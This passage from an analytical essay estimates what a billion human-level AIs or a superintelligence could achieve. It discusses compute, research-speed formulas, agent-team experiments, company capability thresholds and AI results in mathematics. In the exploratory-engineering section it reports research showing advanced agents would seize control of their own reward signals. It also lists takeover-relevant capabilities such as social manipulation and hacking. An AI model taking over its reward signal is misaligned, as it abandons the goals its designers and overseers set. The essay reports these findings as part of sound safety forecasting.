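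Missing information can also make a "no" carry over. Suppose there are two theories of how a new paint fades. They agree about its first two years outdoors and disagree about its fifth, and the oldest test panel has been outside for two years. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two theories:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under theory A ÷ probability of the evidence under theory B).

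Because both theories predict the same results for the first two years, the ratio in brackets is 1, and the panels' results from those years don't change the odds. This is true for both a human chemist and a superintelligence. But to be certain that a superintelligence could not choose between the theories today, we would have to know that no other existing data could help. Old experiments on similar pigments might distinguish the theories in a way no chemist has noticed.

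There is a theoretical maximum for how much any system can learn from its data. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent earns a higher expected reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, when simpler environments are weighted more heavily. No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation, so nobody can build it, but it gives an upper bound on what a superintelligence could do. A population of human-level AIs gives a lower bound, and the gap between the two is enormous.

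### Exploratory engineering

Physicists and engineers were estimating what unbuilt machines could do long before anyone used the billion-AI thought experiment. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the laws of physics allow someone to write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. To fit, the pages would have to shrink by a factor of 25,000. The smallest dots in the printed pictures would shrink from about a fifth of a millimetre across to about 8 nanometres, or some thirty metal atoms, so each dot would still contain plenty of atoms. Feynman could work this out without knowing what tool people would use to do the writing.

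Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing molecular nanotechnology, later named this kind of research *exploratory engineering*. It studies what known physical laws permit, regardless of the tools available at the time. Drexler left wide margins for error in his designs and gave up some performance to make them easier to analyze, because he wanted to show that at least this much was possible.

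*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) gives several examples of successful exploratory engineering. Scientists worked out the physics of spaceflight before anyone launched a spacecraft, and Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before engineers built them. In 2007, scientists in Israel printed the whole Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. These examples are all successes, so they do not show how often such analyses are wrong.

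Exploratory engineering can show that a device is possible, but not how long it would take to develop. No one could have predicted from Turing's mathematics when engineers would build a computer. The lower-bound argument also assumes a workforce of a stated size and ability, so forecasters can estimate when the device could be developed.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard apply exploratory engineering to AI by studying mathematical models of agents, mostly versions of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. They describe a 2011 result by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who showed that several kinds of advanced agent would take direct control of the signals that reward them. Similarly, in the 1950s, rats that could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains did so repeatedly, even instead of eating. In 2012 Hibbard showed that an agent can avoid this behavior if it knows something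 about its environment in advance and pursues a goal that its designers define in terms of its internal model of the world, instead of a reward signal.

Unlike the lower-bound argument, these results predict what an agent would do, but they depend on the agent's form. They hold only for systems whose mathematical structure resembles the model. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that some experts doubt that approximations of AIXI will lead to human-level AI.

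### Superpowers and crucial capabilities

Bostrom's 2014 book describes a superintelligence's abilities by the tasks it could accomplish, and lists six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production. A system has a superpower if it is good enough at the task, whatever skills it uses and however its makers built it. Bostrom expects a full superintelligence to have all six, but a system that began with only the ability to improve its own intelligence could use it to acquire the others.

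Sotala adapted this idea in a 2018 book chapter about the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Sotala's "crucial capabilities" are those that could enable an AI to cause one, and they might appear in anything from a narrow AI to a full superintelligence. An AI that could shut down a continent's electricity grids would be dangerous even if it were mediocre at everything else. This kind of threshold works well for AIs with uneven abilities, because it requires only the skills needed for a particular task.

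### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies now use thresholds of this kind to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says that the first version defined levels of capability and the protections each one required, and that Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the protections in place in time. GovAI adds that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

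The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for automated research. A set of models meets it if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. Like the billion-AI thought experiment, this threshold compares AI with a human workforce. It applies regardless of how many models do the work or how Anthropic trained them.

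The policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons also specifies that the AI's users are a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading universities. A model meets the threshold if it lets such a team do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic needs a fixed date for the same reason that Genewein and colleagues limited their experts to the technology of 2010. Without one, each new model would make the next look less important. The definition covers expertise, staff and money, but not the fourth quantity, because it sets no deadline.

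OpenAI's thresholds also describe tasks. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets measurable thresholds in several areas of risk, including cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, explains the most serious cybersecurity level, called Critical. A model at this level can "find previously unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them" against a wide range of strongly defended targets, with little human direction, as long as it has suitable tools. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, so the wording may change.

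A threshold that does not mention architecture can still be hard to apply. Anthropic also considers its research threshold met if AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. "Twice the rate" means two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Readers could take an earlier version of the threshold to mean that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic (2026) reworded it in April to rule that out, because doubling research inputs does not necessarily double progress.

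This version of the threshold concerns an effect, so judging it requires estimating how fast AI would have improved without automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed the threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had seen a private version of Anthropic's report. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, writes that by METR's calculation the private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. On November 9, Zinner notes, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day Anthropic stated in a securities filing that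 it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Companies also find it harder to show that a model cannot do something than that it can. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities, and it needed further tests to conclude that Astra had them. A model may fail a test because the testers used it badly. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that some of its tests had omitted basic ways to improve a model's performance, such as asking it to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. By February 2026, however, it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached an earlier version of its research threshold, and doing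 so required more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

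## How much work would a billion human-level AIs get done?

A capability threshold is partly an amount of thinking, so a forecaster comparing a billion AIs with such a threshold has to estimate how much thinking the AIs would do. That depends on whether anyone could run that many and how much each extra AI would add to the total. Extra AIs might add little if they repeat one another's discoveries, wait for one another's results, or all get stuck at the same point.

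### Could anyone run a billion AIs?

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky bases his estimate of several hundred million copies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. His figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who reasoned from the computing power of the human brain.

Round numbers reproduce his result. Suppose training takes 10^30 operations and each running copy takes 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so a copy uses about 3.2 × 10^21 operations in a year, and

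10^30 ÷ (3.2 × 10^21) ≈ 3 × 10^8.

The company that trained the AI could use the same computers to run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky noted that several hundred million is over a thousand times Google's workforce and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He thought the AIs could then earn money to rent more computers, until there were billions of copies.

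This estimate is now mostly of historical interest, because language models allow a more direct one. They read and write text as tokens, which are pieces about three-quarters of a word long. Training a model with *N* parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, and generating one token takes about 2*N*. If a company spends as much computing power on running the model as it spent on training it, the model can generate

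6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* tokens.

*N* cancels out, so the result is the same for a large model and a small one. Suppose *D* is 10^14, about seven times what Meta used for its Llama 3 model in 2024. The company then gets 3 × 10^14 tokens. An AI that generates ten tokens a second produces about 3.2 × 10^8 in a year, so the company could run about a million AIs for a year. Ten tokens a second is close to human speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or a little over eight tokens a second.

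A 2024 forum post, *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, reached a similar number by counting chips. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 running that model can generate about 2,000 tokens a second, enough for 50 copies at 40 tokens a second each. The cluster could therefore run 1.2 million copies at once.

Both results are hundreds of times smaller than Karnofsky's. By his figures, training an AI takes as much compute as running one copy for 300 million years, but training a language model on 10^14 tokens takes only as much as running one copy for a million years.

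Running a billion AIs for a year would take a thousand times more computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of *effective compute*, which counts better software as extra hardware. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Multiplying these gives a factor of about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes three years.

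Other growth rates give somewhat different dates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the number of AIs of a fixed ability could grow 25-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to just over two years. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a fixed workload to fall at least fourfold a year even if spending on hardware stopped growing. At fourfold, the wait would be five years. All these dates assume that companies use the gains to run more copies. They may instead run larger, more capable models, in which case the number of AIs would grow more slowly.

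### How many AIs could today's chips run?

A company can use more computing power than that of one training run. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the chips it already used to serve customers, which were equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. Based on the number of chips and the number of messages users sent, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day.

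The difficult step is deciding how many tokens equal a day's work. Thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours is equivalent to about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would match the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Earlier estimates divided computing power by that of a human brain, a method that gives only about 100,000 workers for OpenAI.

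By January 2026, the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is 31 times the number in Epoch AI's calculation for OpenAI. If all of those chips ran models as OpenAI's did, the estimate would rise from 7 million workers to about 220 million, with an interval from 12 million to 9 billion.

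A cruder method gives a similar answer. Casey Milkweed estimated in *Compute as People* that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in about half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, 15 million H100s would do 30 million hours of work every hour. Running day and night, they would do as much work in a year as 130 million people who each work 2,000 hours.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026. One of its methods is to take the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay AI companies and calculate how many full-time AI workers that money would pay for. This measures the AI work that people currently buy, which may be far less than the chips could do.

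These estimates cover only tasks that present models can perform, and nobody knows how much computing power a human-level AI would need for an hour's work. If it needed a hundred times as much as today's models, the estimate of 220 million workers would fall to about 2 million, and reaching a billion from there would take nearly three years at tenfold growth a year. A billion is still a reasonable number to assume, because companies could plausibly reach it within several years of building the first human-level AI if they kept adding chips and improving their software.

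### From a billion workers to a rate of progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that roughly ten million people work as researchers. A billion AIs would be a hundred times as many, and they would work more than a hundred times as many hours, since an AI can run day and night. But a hundred times as many researchers would probably not make discoveries a hundred times as fast.

Economists often describe research with a formula like this:

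rate of progress = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

*S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the current level of technology, and *α* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers add. It is below 1 if people who work at the same time duplicate one another's results, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent *β* measures how much harder discoveries become once researchers have made the easy ones, an effect called "fishing out". A hundred times as many researchers make progress 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast if *λ* is 0.5, and about 32 times as fast if it is 0.75.

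MacAskill and Moorhouse set *λ* at 0.75, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assumed that value. They also cite some evidence from two other economists, Jones and Williams, that *λ* is above 0.5. The evidence is weak because it is hard to infer *λ* from past growth. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold while the rate of progress stayed roughly the same, and either kind of diminishing return could explain this. In the formula, if the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, technology eventually improves by *λ* × 4 ÷ *β* per cent a year. That is 1.25 per cent with *λ* at 0.75 and *β* at 2.4, and 1.29 per cent with *λ* at 1 and *β* at 3.1. The two versions fit the past almost equally well, but a hundredfold increase in researchers would speed up progress 32 times in the first and 100 times in the second.

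AIs may also do better than the human record suggests, because every copy of an AI is equally able. Among humans, the most able people tend to become researchers first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse, attribute about half of the apparent stepping on toes to this decline. If correcting for it raised *λ* from 0.75 to about 0.875, the gain would be 56 times instead of 32.

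The exponent matters less over a decade than it does at the start. Suppose that a billion AIs begin work at once, their number stays fixed, and for each *λ* we choose the *β* that reproduces past growth of 1.25 per cent a year. After *t* years they will have made

ln(1 + 0.04*λ* × 100^*λ* × *t*) ÷ 0.04*λ*

years' worth of progress at the old rate.

| Exponent *λ* | Speed-up at the start | Progress in the first year | Progress in ten years |
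|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 9 years' worth | 55 years' worth |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 22 years' worth | 78 years' worth |
| 1 | 100 times | 40 years' worth | 93 years' worth |

A faster start uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so estimates of the initial speed that differ tenfold lead to estimates of the decade's progress that differ less than twofold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the number of AIs to keep growing. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years and brings over 300 years' worth of progress.

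Nobody has ever multiplied the world's researchers by a hundred in a short time, so the formula may not hold for an increase that large. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version in which researchers take on the work that divides easily first. Progress then depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, so each further increase helps less. If that version matches an exponent of 0.75 at today's numbers, a hundredfold increase makes progress only about 4.5 times as fast. All these calculations assume research needs only thinking, so time spent waiting for experiments would lower the figures further.

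The lower-bound argument is safest with the least favourable of these numbers, a 4.5-fold speedup in research. If a billion AIs could do a task even with that speedup, the conclusion does not depend on which formula is right.

### Do many ordinary minds add up to a better one?

An average rate of progress does not show whether a large group could solve a problem that is too hard for any of its members. Humans have done something like this. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on groups of cooperating AIs, argues that chimpanzees lost control of their surroundings to humanity as a whole rather than to a single clever human. Millions of humans became far more capable together than any of them was alone by building on one another's knowledge over many generations.

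AIs have some advantages over people in working this way. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company can copy an AI along with everything it has learned. If one copy spends a month mastering a branch of chemistry, the company can have a million copies that know it the next day, whereas each person has to learn the subject separately. Similar AIs can also share the changes that learning makes to their parameters.

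It is uncertain how well this sharing would work, and commenters on the 2024 forum post disagreed about it. One argued that training a model for a new task tends to make it slightly worse at others, so nobody could merge a million specialists into a single model equally good at everything. Another replied that developers already train single models on thousands of processors at once and combine the results, and that the copies could send anything they learned to a central model, which would send back regular updates.

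Coordination also becomes harder as a group grows. Among *n* workers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which for a billion AIs is about 5 × 10^17, so they could not all talk to one another. Human organisations deal with this by having managers, and AIs could do the same. A billion AIs would need nine levels of coordinators if each coordinator could follow the work of ten others, but only three if each could follow a thousand. Genewein and colleagues think that AIs could use fewer levels than people do because they can exchange information much faster.

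Some work has to happen in order, however many workers there are. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, says that if a fraction *p* of a task can be split among *N* workers, they finish it

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

times as fast as one worker. If 95 per cent of a task can be split, even a billion workers are at most 20 times as fast. A project that would take one AI ten years would still take them six months. Making each AI ten times faster would cut that to about 18 days, which is why speed can be worth more than numbers.

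*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested this rule on teams of AI agents (AIs that work through many steps and use tools). The researchers divided tasks into parts, controlled which parts had to wait for others, and assigned each part to an agent in advance. Larger teams finished sooner when the parts could be done at the same time, but were hardly any faster when each part depended on the one before.

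The most serious doubt is that copies may all fail in the same way. If each attempt at a problem has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent, and with ten thousand attempts a success is almost certain. But if a problem requires an idea that no copy can have, even a billion attempts will fail. Identical AIs may share more blind spots than a varied group of people would.

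In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, played a game against "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves, and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. Kasparov won. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the game as an example of how greater ability can outweigh vastly greater numbers. It is a weak test of what groups can do, since voting on each move is a poor way to use tens of thousands of players. *AGIs as collectives* similarly claims that a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together, because the parts of a single brain develop to fit one another. The essay adds that reorganising a group is much easier than redesigning a brain.

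A group can solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone if the problem breaks down into steps that are each doable by some member, and if someone can find those steps. It helps if members can recognise a correct step, since otherwise a large group produces more wrong answers along with the right ones.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure when teams of agents do better than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each team had the same total computing power as a single agent, so members of larger teams had less each. On average, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the results varied very widely.

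In financial analysis, a single agent scored 0.35 and a team with a coordinator scored 0.63, an improvement of 81 per cent. One member could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. In a planning game that involves crafting objects from materials, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the object. A team split looking up the recipe and checking the materials between separate agents, although neither job needed its own agent, and then used up its budget on messages.

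These teams had at most four agents and used models from 2025. The experiment also held the total budget fixed, whereas in the billion-AI thought experiment each additional AI brings its own computing power. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) comes closer to that case, with up to 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. When the copies worked separately and only the best result counted, the first 20 produced 60 to 94 per cent of the gain from about 100, depending on the task. When the copies communicated in teams, adding more of them kept improving the results for longer. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the score by 1.27 per cent in teams, compared with 0.64 per cent for separate copies. With 100 agents, the best arrangement was several medium-sized teams rather than one large team.

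In the same experiments, teams of ten small models overtook agents that ran GPT-5.6-sol, a leading OpenAI model, at equal cost. This is direct evidence that weaker AIs can make up for their lack of ability with numbers, at least on some tasks. The comparison may favour the small model, because the researchers priced it by the cost of chip time but priced GPT-5.6-sol by the token, and token prices may include OpenAI's profit.

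Letting one AI think longer can work better than dividing the same amount of computation among several. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared the two approaches on competitive programming problems. With about 160,000 tokens, a model that repeatedly checked and refined one solution scored about 0.49, while one that made separate attempts and chose the best scored about 0.45. The separate attempts took less time because they could run at once. Combining the two approaches gave the best results.

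Large teams often coordinate badly. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents and found that the models it used were largely unable to coordinate in teams of 50 or 100. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a team from 10 agents to 20 let most models complete more tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent and o3-mini's from 95.4 to 46.8 per cent. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), Wu, Liang and Hu had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and then rose, which they attribute to coordination overhead. That measure does not show whether the larger teams built better software.

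*AIRA_2* (2026), a study of AI research agents, models performance with a formula based on the logarithm of the number of agents times the logarithm of the time they spend. In such a formula, going from a thousand agents to a million adds roughly as much performance as going from one to a thousand. The researchers built diminishing returns into the formula from the start, so the formula is not independent evidence that returns diminish.

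These experiments used at most about a hundred agents, and a billion is ten million times as many. But a billion AIs could work in small groups that read one another's results, as most of the world's ten million researchers do, rather than as one team. The experiments suggest that such groups would gain most on problems that are easy to divide into parts, and that with current models each group should probably have around ten members rather than a hundred.

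### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI used a far larger group of agents to solve one of the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

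OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into a form a computer could check.

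Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work. They generated about 130 billion tokens, roughly 40 a second per agent, and sent 2.7 million messages, about one per agent every 20 minutes. By Epoch AI's second method of converting tokens into human work, the run was equivalent to 65 to 650 years of one person's full-time work. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

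This shows that thousands of agents can work on a single hard problem for days and produce a correct result, but not that the problem needed thousands. OpenAI reported no comparison with a smaller group, and nearly 100 of its agents had already solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. That took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than a hundredth of the 880,000 used on this one. Adding agents also doesn't necessarily shorten the work in proportion. A billion AIs would supply 880,000 agent-hours in about three seconds, but they would be very unlikely to find the proof in that time, because later steps depended on earlier ones.

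The run also doesn't show that many ordinary minds can add up to a better one, because OpenAI used a model it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a further trained version during the run. Ten thousand copies of a weaker model might never have found the proof. To separate the effects of numbers and ability, OpenAI would have to repeat the run with fewer agents and with weaker ones.

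People contributed too. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. When the agents solved the problem without viscosity, staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Staff later had another AI system collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on, including to the group that succeeded. Scientific American reported that the agents' approach, called forcing, came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted the method after learning of his progress with Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was released.

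Mathematics suits large groups of AIs unusually well. The agents needed no laboratory, they could try many approaches at once, and a computer could confirm that the final proof was correct. A group of the same size developing a new material would have to make and test samples, and more agents would not make the samples form faster.

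## Which tasks yield to thought, and which wait for experiments?

AIs that develop a new material have to wait for the samples to form, but they can still finish sooner than people would, because they do the rest of the work faster. Amdahl's law, which limits what extra workers can add, also gives the overall speed-up here:

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

where *p* is now the fraction of the project's time spent thinking and *s* is how many times faster the thinking becomes.

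Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of thinking and one of experiments. AIs that think 100 times faster do the nine years of thinking in about 33 days. The experiments still take a year, so the project takes 1.09 years and goes about nine times faster. Even if the thinking took no time, the experiments would still take a year, so the project could never go more than ten times faster.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Largest possible speed-up |
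|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 100 times | no limit |

These are shares of calendar time, which can be very different from shares of working hours. A drug company's staff may spend nearly all their working hours at their desks and still have to wait years for patients to respond to treatment.

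Once the thinking takes only 33 days, making the AIs another ten times faster saves a month, but halving the time spent on experiments saves six months. A company with a large AI workforce would therefore soon put most of it to work planning better experiments or looking for ways to do without them. Amdahl's law leaves this out because it holds the length of the slow part fixed. The limit it gives on speedup applies to one plan for a project, and a better plan may have a higher limit.

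### What limits the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei applies an idea from economics to intelligence. An air force that is short of planes gains little by recruiting pilots. He suggests asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. He lists five factors that could limit the benefit.

The first limit on what intelligence can do is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to do experiments in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The third is that some systems are so complex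 or chaotic that extra intelligence hardly improves predictions. The fourth is constraints from people, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials, and the last is physical law.

Of the five, only physical law is certain to be permanent. A shortage of data is often a matter of time, since someone could build a new instrument to supply it. People can change their own rules. Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, then less as it finds more ways around them. He rejects the idea that superior AI would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. The range between those views is wide, and he says the key question is how fast the changes happen and in what order.

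The list is most useful for asking how long each experiment in a particular task takes, how many must happen in sequence, and whose permission they require. From the answers, a forecaster can estimate the data, equipment and time in the task's capability threshold. These are upper estimates, because a billion AIs might find a plan with fewer slow steps.

### How much can a mind learn from a few observations?

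People disagree most about the need for data. *That Alien Message* combines a story with an argument that humans use only a tiny part of the information they receive. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky grants that, in theory, one additional bit of data can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But at this limit, 20 bits are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, since 2^20 is about a million. Each image in the story has over four million bits. He concludes that people who appeal to the limit wrongly assume it must be close to what they are used to.

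In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed reply, which accepts that such a mind would learn a lot from the first few frames. From two images in which the apple has turned slightly, it could work out that the red patch is a three-dimensional solid, and a third frame would let it begin to study acceleration. Later frames quickly add less, and frame 21 contains almost nothing that the first 20 did not. A picture's size in bits is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone can learn from it, since even a very expensive camera takes black pictures with its lens cap on.

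The reply also shows that a webcam can't detect the effect that matters. Newton's theory is that all masses attract one another. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of

6.7 × 10^−11 × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons.

Dividing the force by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10^−11 metres per second squared, so in ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, roughly the width of a dozen hydrogen atoms. (titotal didn't divide by the mass and so gives a distance about ten times smaller, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple's gravity pulls on it. On video, two apples fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, which would look like evidence against Newton's theory of gravity to a mind that had never heard of the Earth.

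Such a mind would also have simpler explanations available, such as that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's explanation, it would have to suppose an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from telescopes, which showed that Mercury's orbit turned by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicted, and that starlight bent as it passed the Sun. titotal also reveals that the apple and the grass used to illustrate the reply were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither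 theory of gravity.

Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than the one titotal refutes. He wrote that the superintelligence would have general relativity under consideration, and titotal takes this to mean it would give the theory a decent probability. Mathematicians invented the geometry that Einstein used before anyone had a physical use for it, so a powerful mind might well invent the theory from very little data. But it couldn't rely on the theory in its designs until observations favoured the theory over the alternatives. Even in the story, the humans use more than the images. Before they build their nanomachines, they read the aliens' physics papers, which include experimental results, and then send orders to the aliens' laboratories.

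A real superintelligence would begin with far more than three frames, as titotal acknowledges. It could read the whole scientific literature and could probably make some discoveries by connecting the right results. AlphaFold, for example, learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on a public archive of structures that experimenters had taken decades to determine. Biologists then no longer needed a new experiment for every protein whose shape they wanted to know, but AlphaFold could not have learned to make these predictions without the old experiments.

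### Mathematics

Mathematics needs no experiments of this kind, so it shows what AI can do when the work is almost all thinking. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* suggests that AI's effect on a field depends on where the field lies on a scale from deductive to inductive, with mathematics at the deductive end.

The best measure of the change in mathematics comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

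An older estimate gives a sense of how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half remained unproved a century after they were proposed. At that rate, the chance that a given problem will be solved within six months is 1 − 2^(−0.005), or about 0.35 per cent, so the expected number of solutions among 100 problems is about 0.35. The actual number was about 90 times higher. The comparison is rough because AI Impacts took its conjectures from Wikipedia and warns that various biases probably distort the result.

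In August 2026 the security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier 2026) that most of these successes were of two limited kinds: counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and applications of known techniques that experts had not thought to try on the problem. In the later count, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so the count doesn't support the idea that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. It doesn't show how many of the proofs used new techniques.

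Checking can also be very quick. On Friday, November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines long, written in a language that computers can check. By Saturday, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several checking programs.

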